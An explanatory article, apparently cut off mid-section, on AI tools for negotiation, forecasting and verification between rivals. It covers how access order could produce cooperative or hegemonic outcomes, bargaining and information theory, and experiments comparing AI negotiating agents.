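# Order of access to AI coordination tools: cooperative and hegemonic outcomes

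## What are AI coordination tools, and why might it matter who gets them first?

AI coordination tools are AI systems that people or organisations use to bargain, forecast what others will do, or verify that others keep an agreement. Much of the interest in them comes from researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. They argue that rival states and rival AI companies may soon need agreements they would struggle to reach without help, such as a joint decision to develop powerful systems more cautiously.

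Rivals may not get these tools at the same time. An actor that gets them first could use its advantage to find a settlement that suits everyone, or to impose its own terms. Nobody has documented a state winning a major negotiation through a monopoly on AI, so for now any answer has to rely on theory, experiments with AI negotiators, and partly similar older cases.

### Three kinds of tool

The fullest description of these tools comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) named automated negotiation, treaty verification and forecasting among the applications that could help people through that transition, and argued for building them early. Two sets of design sketches followed in 2026. They describe products that could be built and include guesses about how feasible each one is, but they report no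 trials.

For negotiation, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes giving each party an AI delegate that acts on its behalf. The delegate reads the background documents and asks its principal (the person or body it represents) about anything unclear, to learn what the principal wants. The delegates then communicate through a separate mediator system run by a trusted third party. The mediator can receive each side's secrets without passing them on, and it searches for deals that all the parties would like. The delegates bring these deals to their principals for a decision.

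Suppose two governments are dividing a fishery. One cares most about its cod quota and the other about the length of the season, but neither will admit it for fear of having to concede more in return. A mediator that holds both facts in confidence can propose that each government give way on the issue it cares less about. This is value creation, which means increasing the surplus, the parties' combined gain from a deal compared with no deal. However, a party can sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, and Forethought concedes that the security a high-stakes negotiation would need does not exist yet.

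Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes forecasting aids. A user would type a question in ordinary language, and the system would turn it into several precise questions whose answers can be checked later. It would then look up how often similar events have happened, search for further evidence (possibly including the user's private data) and return probabilities. A companion tool would simulate a scenario hundreds of times, with AI models playing the main actors. A negotiator could use either tool to estimate how a rival government would respond to a demand. Forethought rates current forecasting systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but says their calibration is inconsistent, meaning that events given a 70% probability do not reliably happen 70% of the time. It also notes that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions.

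Verification is the hardest of the three to build. In Forethought's sketch, one organisation wants to prove something to another without sharing its files. The two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all the confidential records, requests anything that seems missing, and writes a report that gives its conclusions and says whether it thinks it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both organisations receive the report, and the auditor's operator then deletes the data. Forethought's earlier paper applies the idea to treaties, with AI systems as arms inspectors that a state could trust not to leak what they saw. The useful versions need very high reliability, particularly against a party that doctors its records before the auditor arrives.

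Some of these tools are more useful than others to a party acting alone. A government can use a delegate or a forecasting system without its rival's cooperation, or even its knowledge. An auditor or a mediator is of little use unless both sides accept its findings or proposals, so a government that had the only good auditor could not exploit it in secret in the same way. It could still decide who can use the auditor and on what terms, and its rival would have to decide whether to trust a machine that the other side built.

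### The warning about access

Forethought favours building these tools, but it attaches a condition to several of them. The clearest case is charter tech, its name for software that examines a constitution, a treaty or a company's voting rules and predicts how people will behave under them. Software that helps people find and close loopholes can also help others exploit them. Forethought warns that without wide access, charter tech could do harm by making corporate takeovers of institutions or even coups easier. It thinks the software could be very beneficial if it is transparent and many people have it.

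Forecasting raises a similar worry. Forethought thinks tools for strategic awareness are most likely to do good if they are widely distributed. If forecasts keep improving as users put more computing power into them, the actors who can afford the best forecasts could outmanoeuvre everyone else and grow even richer. The 2025 paper adds that small cliques might use coordination tools to gain and hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

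These arguments rest on plausibility. Forethought thinks the forecasting tools would do more good than harm, but it calls this a judgement call. In the coordination sketches, it says it has not seen a convincing analysis of which designs are best. It expects the tools to arrive whether or not cautious people build them, which is a large part of its case for going ahead.

An opposing consideration came up when Lizka, a researcher who writes with Forethought's authors, discussed this work on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader feared that a government with authoritarian leanings could get better strategic insight first and use it to make its power permanent, perhaps without the public ever learning that the technology existed. Lizka agreed that differences in access and adoption matter. Another participant noted that it often takes less effort to check whether a proposal concentrates power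 than to devise one that does. That would favour the defenders, but only if they can see the proposal, which they couldn't if the lead were secret.

### Orders of access and kinds of outcome

Order of access means who gets a tool, in what sequence and with what delay. The actor that has it first is the leader, and an actor that gets it later or never is a follower. There are three basic orders:

- one actor has the tool and nobody else gets it;
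- one actor has it first and others follow;
- all the actors get it at once.

When a follower does catch up, the lead time is the delay between the leader getting a capability and the follower getting an equal one. A product with the same name may do much less, so getting it doesn't necessarily end the lead. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether someone has an AI agent, how good the agent is, and how many they can run. Two foreign ministries could receive the same negotiating agent on the same morning, but one might have the computing power to run ten copies and the other ten thousand. The paper adds that even identical agents will serve some users better than others, because some people are more skilled at using them. Real releases can therefore only approach strictly simultaneous access.

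The question of who gets AI coordination tools first is separate from the question of which AI capabilities appear first. *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025) addresses the second question, asking whether AI will first transform, for example, the economy or the way people understand events and make decisions. Forethought hopes that better tools for understanding and coordination will come early, so that people have them before they face the most dangerous systems. The tools could come early whether one government held all of them or they were spread across the world.

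In a cooperative outcome, the parties reach an agreement that gives each side a substantial share of the gains, and they revise it jointly. In a hegemonic outcome, the leader sets terms that others accept because refusing is worse, and that they cannot revise without the leader's consent. Because each definition covers both how the gains are divided and who controls later changes, some cases are mixed. A follower might accept a poor deal but keep the right to reopen it next year, or it might get generous terms that the leader alone can withdraw.

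### The basic bargaining model

A simple model of bargaining between rivals helps show what a coordination tool could change. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard model in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), where he asked why states ever fight, given that fighting harms both sides and they could in principle agree beforehand on whatever the fight would have decided.

Suppose two states, A and B, must divide 100 units of something they both want, such as territory. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units in the conflict. On average, then, A gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These are their outside options, meaning what each gets without a deal. A will therefore accept no less than 50, and B will concede no more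 than 70 because it insists on keeping at least 30.

Any division that gives A between 50 and 70, the bargaining range, leaves both states better off than a fight. In Fearon's notation, with the whole prize worth 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the costs of conflict to each side. The width of the range is the sum of these costs, here 20 units, which is also the surplus the states share by not fighting. A's chance of winning affects only where the range lies, not its width.

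For this result, Fearon assumes that the states can divide the prize finely, that neither enjoys gambling, and that there is one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The "conflict" can be a war, a trade dispute, an arms race or any other costly failure to agree. Fearon argues that bargaining between rational states can still fail for essentially two reasons. Each state may have private information (something relevant to the deal that the other does not know) and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

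### What a tool can change

*Bargaining skill moves the deal within the range.* Suppose that evenly matched negotiators would settle at 60, which leaves each state 10 units better off than fighting. A holds more of the territory than B, but only because it would be likelier to win a war, and the two share the surplus equally. Now A gets a better negotiating delegate and the settlement moves to 68. A's extra 8 units come entirely out of B's share. This is value claiming, taking a larger part of a surplus that has stayed the same size. Skill alone cannot carry A past 70. Fearon shows that a state which knows its opponent's limit, and can present it with a choice between giving way and fighting, will push right up to that limit and stop there. (A good delegate might also bring in other issues and so create value, as in the fishery, but with one prize to divide there is nothing to trade.)

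*Forecasting reduces misjudgement of the range.* Suppose B is overconfident and puts A's chance of victory at 0.3 instead of 0.6. B will then concede at most 30 + 10 = 40, while A still demands at least 50, so the states fight even though a range of 20 units actually exists. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once B's estimate falls more than 0.2 below A's. A may also overestimate B's cost of war. If A puts it at 20 units instead of 10, it may demand 75, believing that B would concede up to 80. B refuses, and the surplus of 20 is lost.

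How much a forecasting tool helps depends on why the two sides disagree. Fearon separates disagreements that arise because one side holds a secret from those that arise because war is complicated and analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts. Better software can clearly help with the second kind. It can do less about a secret such as a hidden weapon, which its owner may have good reason to conceal or exaggerate.

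It also matters whose error the tool corrects. If only A has the tool and B is the overconfident state, A learns that B is wrong, but the two still can't reach a deal unless B believes the forecast. B has good reason to distrust a forecast that comes from its rival and implies B should make concessions. A would therefore gain more from a system both sides trust than from being the only state with the tool.

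*Verification makes promises credible.* Suppose the states agree that A gets 60, but B could cheat in secret and leave A with 30. If A thinks there is an even chance of this, the agreement is worth 45 to it on average, less than the 50 it expects from fighting, so it refuses to sign. Now suppose an auditor would probably catch any cheating in time for A to respond. B has less to gain from cheating, and the risk falls to one in ten. The agreement is now worth 57 to A, so it signs. B also gains, since it gets 40 instead of the 30 it would have had without an agreement. Even with an auditor, though, B's promise is credible only if A can and will respond to a breach.

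*Greater general power moves the range itself.* Suppose A acquires a military advantage that raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. Its outside option rises to 70 and B's falls to 10, so the range becomes 70 to 90. Even if A negotiates as badly as possible, it now gets 70, the most that skilful negotiation could have won it before. Power can also change the costs of war. If war becomes twice as costly for B and nothing else changes, the original range widens to 50 to 80. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can also cause bargaining to break down.

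### Why a lead in tools is different from a lead in power

The example shows why the distinction between a lead in negotiating skill and a lead in power matters in practice. A lead in negotiating skill can deprive B of most of the surplus, but B can always fall back on its outside option of 30. A lead in power lowers that outside option, to 10 in the example, and B will then accept terms it would earlier have gone to war to avoid. This makes it much easier to meet the conditions for a hegemonic outcome, in which followers accept the leader's terms because refusal is worse.

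The distinction also affects how to read the evidence. An experiment in which a strong AI negotiator beats a weak one measures skill within a range that the experimenter has fixed. It cannot show what happens when the stronger side can also change the range. A monopoly on a weapon changes the range by altering what happens if talks fail, but it need not make anyone a better negotiator. In a real settlement, an outsider who sees only that A got nearly 70 units cannot tell whether A bargained very well over the old range or poorly over a new one.

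With AI, the two leads may well come at the same time. A general-purpose model that can draft offers and predict a rival's reply can also write software and help with research, including research of military value. Sharp and colleagues discuss agents that negotiate deals in the same framework as large groups of agents that run simulations for drug discovery, and they expect an advantage in the quality of agents to compound with an advantage in their number. A leader that keeps such a model to itself has both leads. But it could offer the follower a negotiation service that runs on the model and keep the model's other uses for itself. If those other uses had already raised A's chance of winning to 0.8, B would negotiate as well as A, but the bargaining range would be 70 to 90.

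## Does better information make a bargainer stronger or weaker?

In the basic bargaining model, a good forecast could lead an overconfident state to accept a deal it would otherwise have refused. But a bargainer can also lose by becoming better informed, usually because the other side knows this and behaves differently. Most of the evidence for such losses is mathematical theory, and a few laboratory experiments with human bargainers support parts of it. None of this evidence tests AI forecasting tools.

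### Where more information cannot hurt

Someone who decides alone never loses from free information. A farmer choosing between two crops can look at a weather forecast and, if it is useless, plant what she would have planted anyway. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell made this idea precise. He showed that one information source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when its user could blur it to imitate the other. For example, someone with a thermometer reading can blur it into "warm" or "cold", but can't recover the reading from the word "warm" alone.

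The result also holds in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* confirms that each player gains from knowing more. This is because each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. A player who learns something new can still use that strategy, and it guarantees the same result even against an opponent who knows what she has learned.

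Better information can leave a bargainer worse off. Both sides lose if they fail to agree, and the other side may respond to her new knowledge by walking away, even if she keeps to her old strategy. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related loss in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their crops, each worth 100, but not which. They would agree to share whatever survives, so that each is sure of 50. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer with the safe crop will refuse, and they lose the chance to insure against the hail. Before learning whose crop was safe, both would have preferred that nobody publish the forecast.

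Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identified a class of games in which everyone gains from more information. Roughly, one outcome has to be best for all the players, as when two ships' captains both want to avoid the same storm. Rivals dividing territory are far from meeting this condition, since each wants a different division. An outsider can also exploit the conflict between them. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied an agent who takes no part in a game but has information that matters to the players, and who can influence the outcome by choosing what to tell them. A company that sold forecasts to two rival governments might be in that position.

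One reply is that a bargainer could hide that she is well informed. Neyman (1991) supports this reply in *The positive value of information*. He pointed out that the examples of harmful information compare two different games. The player is ignorant in one and informed in the other, and the other players know which game they are in. If her information improves while theirs stays the same, she cannot end up worse off. An information lead is therefore safe for its holder as long as it stays secret.

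### Three sales

Examples of simple sales show how much the answer depends on what the other side does. In the first two examples, a seller has an item that is worth nothing to her unless she sells it. She names one final price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it.

Suppose an item is worth either 60 or 100 to the buyer, with equal odds, and only he knows which. If the seller asks 60, she always sells. If she asks 100, she sells half the time and averages 50. She therefore asks 60, and the buyer gains 40 half the time, or 20 on average. If a tool reveals his value to the seller, she asks exactly that amount, averages 80 and leaves him no gain. They trade every time in both cases, so the only effect of the information is to move an average of 20 from the buyer to the seller.

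If the lower value is 40 instead of 60, an uninformed seller earns 40 by asking 40 and an average of 50 by asking 100, so she asks 100 and loses half the trades. With the tool, she also sells to the buyer who values the item at 40, which raises her average to 70. The information creates an average surplus of 20 by enabling trades that would otherwise be lost, but the seller keeps all of it and the buyer gets nothing either way.

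In these two sales, the buyer accepts any price up to his own value, whether or not he knows about the tool. Knowing would matter if he had to decide beforehand whether to come. Suppose the trip to the 60-or-100 seller costs him 10, which he pays before he learns what the item is worth to him. He would go if the seller were uninformed, because he would expect to gain 20 from the sale, but not if he knew she could read his value. The seller would therefore profit from her better information only if she hid it.

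In the third sale, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 to its owner, again with equal odds, and one and a half times as much to a buyer. While neither knows which, the asset is worth 50 on average to the owner and 75 to the buyer, and they can trade at 60. Then the owner finds out, and the buyer knows that she has. If he offers less than 100, she will sell only when the asset is worthless. At 100 or more she will always sell, but he would be paying at least 100 for something worth 75 on average. So he makes no offer. The owner is left with an asset worth 50 on average, when she could have sold it for 60, and the buyer loses his expected gain of 15. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

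The damage comes from one side knowing more than the other, not from the information itself. If an independent valuer told both sides what the asset was worth, they could trade it at, say, 125 if it was good and not trade if it was worthless. The owner would average 62.5 and the buyer would gain an average of 12.5, the same total as when neither knew its value.

The owner is tempted to hide her knowledge. If the buyer still thinks she is ignorant and offers 60, she can sell him a worthless asset and keep a good one. On average, she then gets 80 and he loses 30. The table shows the average payoffs in the three sales, with the seller's first and the buyer's second.

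| What the item is worth | Seller uninformed | Seller openly informed | Seller secretly informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 100 to the buyer | 60 and 20 | 80 and 0 | 80 and 0 |
| 40 or 100 to the buyer | 50 and 0 | 70 and 0 | 70 and 0 |
| 0 or 100 to the seller, 1.5 times that to the buyer | 60 and 15 | 50 and 0 | 80 and −30 |

The secret is hard to keep, though, because an ignorant owner would always accept 60, so the owner's first refusal reveals that she is informed. Suspicion alone can also hurt her. If the buyer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she is informed, he expects to lose by paying 60. Above one in two, no price works, because an ignorant owner will not take less than 50. An owner who has no tool then loses the sale too, unless she can prove her ignorance. A state whose rivals merely suspect it of having a forecasting lead could face the same problem.

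### Schelling on ignorance and being out of reach

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that intelligence, skill and strength are not always advantages in a negotiation, and that weakness often helps. For example, a government that could not collect its own taxes might receive aid that donors would refuse to a more capable one.

His argument about ignorance depends on final demands, which a party cannot take back. In the earlier example, two states divide 100 units, and fighting would give A 50 and B 30. If A makes a final demand for 69 first, B has to choose between 31 and a fight worth 30, so it gives in. But if B cannot receive messages, A's demand cannot stop B from making its own, perhaps for 49. If both commit themselves, the demands add up to more than 100 and the states fight. If A knows that B cannot receive messages, only A understands this danger,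 so A has to hold back.

Threats have the same weakness, because they only work on someone who hears and understands them. Schelling notes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. But being away protects the customer only if the racketeer knows about it before he commits himself to the threat.

A forecasting lead could weaken its holder's bargaining position. Suppose A can predict B's position before B announces it. If B knows this, it can commit to an extreme demand, confident that A will foresee it and adjust. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) makes the general point that where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Hiding the lead removes this danger, because B then has no such reason to commit and A can use the forecast freely. But pretending to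 be ignorant is harder than being ignorant, and Schelling thought real ignorance would usually be more convincing. A state that keeps adjusting to its rival's moves before they happen will eventually attract attention.

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested the idea on 592 people, mostly students, in Cologne. A proposer chose between two offers, one of which always paid the proposer more. A coin toss determined whether that offer was also good for the responder or much worse for them than the alternative. The responder knew the result and could accept the offer or reject it, which left both with nothing. Responders frequently rejected the unfavourable offer when proposers also knew the result, but accepted almost everything when proposers did not. Every offer paid responders something, so a responder who cared only about money would have accepted in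 both situations. Conrads and Irlenbusch suggest that people are more forgiving of a bad offer if they can attribute it to chance.

In other versions of the experiment, proposers could choose whether to find out. Responders tended to be more lenient with those who stayed ignorant, even when they could see it was deliberate. The effect was clearer when they couldn't tell deliberate ignorance from bad luck. In the version closest to a secret lead, responders never learned whether the proposer had looked. Few proposers chose to stay ignorant, and responders accepted unfavourable offers quite often. Hiding the knowledge seems to have worked reasonably well, at least between strangers who met once.

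Other experiments gave mixed results. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe one by Roth and Murnighan (1982) in which informed negotiators exploited people who did not know how much money was at stake. They also describe one by Poulsen and Tan (2007) in which responders fixed in advance the lowest offer they would accept. Some proposers could look up that minimum for free, and those who did offered exactly that amount. But responders set higher minimums when proposers could look, because they had worked out that a proposer who saw the minimum would meet it. B behaves like these responders when it digs in. This suggests that a tool for reading a rival's limits may lose some of its value if it is openly advertised, because the rival can change those limits.

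### Why a buyer may prefer to know less

The previous cases mostly concern the stronger party, but information can also hurt the weaker party by changing the price the stronger one charges. *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) considers a buyer who is unsure what an item is worth to him and a seller who sets a take-it-or-leave-it price. The seller knows how well informed the buyer is, but not what he has learned.

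In their main example, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, the item is equally likely to have any value in that range. A buyer who knows nothing about the value will pay up to the average of 50, so the seller charges 50 and the buyer's expected gain is zero. If the buyer knows the exact value, the seller's best price is still 50, but he buys only when the item is worth more than 50, and his expected gain is 12.5.

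He can do much better than either with the right kind of partial information. Suppose he receives an estimate between about 20 and 87, and the chance that it reaches any price *p* in that range is 20/*p*. A seller who charges 20 always sells and earns 20. If she charges 40, she sells half the time and again earns 20 on average. No price earns her more, so she may as well charge 20, as she does in the outcome that Roesler and Szentes identify as best for the buyer. He then pays about 20 for something worth 50 on average, and expects to gain about 30. The information helps him by lowering the price. It doesn't affect his decision to buy, since he buys every time, including when the item turns out to be worth less than 20.

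The buyer could do better still by secretly learning everything, if the seller went on charging 20. He would skip the bad purchases and expect to gain 32. But she would then sell only 80% of the time and earn 16, when a price of 50 would bring her 25. A seller who suspects that the buyer knows more than he admits will therefore raise the price, so the buyer benefits from partial ignorance only if the seller can see that it is real.

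*Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) analyses the case where the seller can't see what the buyer has learned. If information is free, the best stable outcome for both sides is for the buyer to learn everything, which gives him 12.5. In the worst one, he receives the same kind of partial estimate that earned him 30 before, but the seller now charges about 71.5 and he expects only a little over 4. If learning requires any money or attention, the result moves towards this worst outcome as the amount required shrinks to zero. Ravid and colleagues conclude that it may be much better to already have information than to be able to get it with little expense or effort. This is a problem for a follower that gets a forecasting tool but still has to put effort into each forecast, because the other side may expect it not to bother.

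### Finding out before a crisis

In war, unlike in these sales, the information may concern what happens if there is no deal. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn in secret how strong it is, for example through a weapons test or a military exercise. Its rival then makes a final offer, and the state either accepts it or fights.

The two states from before can illustrate their model. A makes the offer, and B expects 30 from fighting. If A believes that B knows no more than this, it offers 30 and keeps 70. Now suppose that B's chance of winning is uncertain, so that its true value from fighting is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 45, and B can find out where. An informed B will reject any offer below its true value. A has to weigh what it gives up by offering more against the 20 units that the two sides together lose in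 a war. A does best by offering 35, which is 20 above the lowest possible value. B accepts two-thirds of the time, and the two fight the other third. Learning its own strength raises B's average payoff from 30 to nearly 37, before subtracting what it spends on the information, while A's falls from 70 to just under 57.

A offers less when B's strength is more uncertain. If B's value from fighting could be anywhere between 5 and 55, the same reasoning leads A to offer an informed B only 25. They fight 60% of the time, and B averages 34. B would average about 36 if A thought it was ignorant and kept offering 30. In the narrow range, B does better if A knows it is informed, because A then offers 35 instead of 30 and B averages nearly 37 instead of about 34. Whether B should hide that it is informed therefore depends on how uncertain its strength was beforehand.

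Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when the cost of investigating is moderate. This is their most surprising result, because one would expect the lowest costs to produce the most secrets and therefore the most wars. In the narrow-range example, B always investigates if doing so costs less than about 1.7 units, and the risk of war is one in three. As the cost rises from there, B investigates less often, so A becomes less sure that it faces an informed opponent. A then lowers its offer from 35 towards 30, which an informed B is more likely to reject, and the risk of war rises to about 43%. Once the cost passes 3.75 units, B stops investigating and the two always settle. If these results hold outside the model, a tool that gradually made such assessments cheaper could suddenly raise the risk of war before lowering it again, though not to zero.

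Rivals can also respond to better intelligence by making themselves harder to read. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, show that states have reason to keep each other guessing about how heavily they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, uses historical examples to point out that states could often prove their strength easily. In his account, they stay secretive when surprise would help them more in battle than disclosure would in negotiations. A better forecasting system may not overcome this secrecy, because a rival gains more from hiding information as the system gets better at using what leaks.

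### When a forecasting lead pays

A forecasting lead is most valuable to a leader that already makes the final offer and would otherwise have asked for too little. The seller who learns whether the buyer's value is 60 or 100 is in this position, as an AI negotiator that knew the other side's limit would be. The leader takes what the follower used to gain from the leader's caution. It doesn't much matter whether the follower finds out that the leader knows its limit, provided that the follower has already entered the negotiation and can't change that limit.

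Both sides can gain from the leader's better information if the leader would otherwise have asked for too much and lost the deal, but the follower needs some way to insist on a share. If the seller knew whether the buyer's value was 40 or 100 but had to charge 5 less than that value, she would average 65 and he would get 5. Both would do better than if she had to guess. When the asset itself is uncertain, as in the third sale, the leader may need to show the follower its forecast in a form the follower can check, or the follower will suspect that every offer is a bad deal.

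An information lead hurts the leader when the follower knows or suspects that the lead exists and the follower has a good response. The follower might refuse to trade, commit to a position first, or avoid the negotiation. Secrecy protects the leader against these responses while it lasts, but the leader has to act on its information to benefit from it, and its actions may reveal what it knows (a familiar problem in codebreaking). A government with a private system might be able to tolerate this risk in a few important negotiations. A company that sells its forecasting system openly cannot hide that the system exists, and its customers' rivals will take the system into account when they bargain.

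## What happens when one side has the better AI negotiator?

Theories of information in bargaining usually assume that each side makes the best use of what it knows. AI agents often don't, so it helps to separate negotiating skill, which lets an agent get more out of the same facts, from extra information, such as the lowest price the other side would accept, which an agent may use badly. Researchers tested both advantages in 2025 and 2026, mostly by having AI agents trade goods for money. Better negotiators usually came out ahead, by an amount that depended on their role and their opponent, but better-informed negotiators often did not.

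### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a real market. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each person's agent then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging platform. The employees could not step in or approve a deal.

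Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees did not know how the versions differed, or that only one of the all-Opus markets was real. In that market, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

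Because people were assigned models at random, Anthropic could measure the model's own effect. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. To compare prices, Anthropic looked at 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. For example, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

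Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 attributed to the buyer's model in the item-by-item comparison, so some of it probably reflects differences in what the two kinds of pairs traded. The item-by-item figures may also be too high, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, and it notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

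The higher prices are value claiming, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The extra deals may have created value, because both sides normally gain from a trade, but they may also have displaced trades that people with Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

The employees gave little sign of noticing any of this. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also showed them what they had bought and sold in each market and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split among people with no real preference, but the sample is also too small to rule one out. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that the employees didn't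 notice a difference, although someone judging a single sale can't know what a better agent would have achieved.

Instructions made less difference than the model. Agents whose owners wanted them to bargain hard were no more likely to sell, and they didn't pay less when buying. They did sell at higher prices, but almost entirely because their asking prices were higher. Anthropic acknowledges that this does not fit easily with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies do affect how well agents perform. If Anthropic's result holds more widely, a follower with a weaker model could not make up for that by telling the model to bargain harder.

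Anthropic ran Project Deal as a pilot. It developed both models and has a commercial interest in showing that the better one is worth having. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered and traded with colleagues for small sums, in a market the company did not try to make competitive. People with more at stake might have checked their agents' work.

### Models from rival companies

Opus and Haiku belong to the same family, and Opus is clearly more capable. When the two sides use models from different companies, the winner is harder to predict. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied this in 9,840 simulated negotiations over a supply contract. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind all the agents in these experiments.) A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. The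 buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely.

The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit when different models negotiated with each other. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max were the top models that Liang and Xu tested from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller OpenAI model.

| Models | Buyer's share when the first model buys | Buyer's share when the second model buys |
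|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 61.2% |

Gemini got more of the profit than GPT-5.2 in both roles, taking 54.3% as the buyer and 57.0% as the seller, an average of about 56%. GPT-5.2 had a slightly larger advantage over a smaller model from the same family, averaging between 58% and 59%.

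Qwen3-Max got about 60% of the profit when it bought from either rival, but only 33.6% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 21.0% when it sold to Gemini. The agents' written reasoning partly explains the difference. Gemini tended to open by claiming more than 80% of the profit, GPT-5.2 argued for fair splits, and Qwen as a seller mostly responded with its costs plus a margin. Liang and Xu cannot say what in the companies' training produced these behaviors.

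They conclude that a model's habits can outweigh its capability. Their evidence is limited because these matches used only the three companies' flagship models, so it doesn't show that a much weaker model with the right habits could beat a much stronger one. But it suggests that an actor can't tell from general capability tests whether it has the better negotiator. It would have to try its model against the other side's, in the role it expects to play.

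Capability had a clearer effect on whether agents avoided losing money. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the weakest group agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they had been instructed to refuse them. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the flagship models. A state in the basic bargaining model would reject any deal worse than its outside option, but a weak AI delegate might accept one. A follower could protect itself fairly easily by checking every proposed deal against its outside option before signing.

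The cost of delay mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much of its profit each side would lose with every extra round. In the matches between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when waiting was expensive for the buyer to about 67% when it was expensive for the seller. Swapping the models changed the buyer's share by about 17 points. A government that can wait might therefore do well even with an ordinary agent. Liang and Xu point out that a user can also tell its agent to act more patient than the user is. But their experiments gave both agents each side's cost of delay as a fact, and a real rival might not believe the other side's claim to be patient.

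### When the better-informed agent does worse

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) kept negotiating skill equal by having each of five models bargain against a copy of itself, and varied only the information each side had. The agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a higher maximum, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. The researchers ran 80 trials for each model in each of four conditions: both agents knew the other's limit, neither did, only the seller did, or only the buyer did.

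In all five models, both sellers and buyers got a smaller share of the surplus when they alone knew the other side's limit than when neither side knew the other's. Informed sellers got between 28% and 42%, depending on the model, and informed buyers got between 32% and 37%. When neither side was informed, sellers got 46% to 60% and buyers got 40% to 53%.

The paper is not entirely consistent about this. Its definition of the two one-sided conditions reverses which side is informed, and one later passage suggests that the uninformed agents made concessions. In the main results, the abstract and the conclusion, being uninformed was an advantage, but this finding depends on the labels in the results being right.

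The protocol may also matter. In theory, the informed side's advantage is clearest when it can make a final offer, as the seller could in the previous section's examples. Here, both agents named their prices at the same time, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw a similar pattern in preliminary tests with alternating offers.

The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors. There was no clear sign that the problem was going away. As an informed seller, GPT-5.5 got 41% of the surplus, up from 33% for GPT-5.2, but as an informed buyer it got 33%, down from 37%.

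Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a weaker version of the same pattern in a more complicated negotiation. Their agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, the worst deal it could accept, to 1, its ideal deal.

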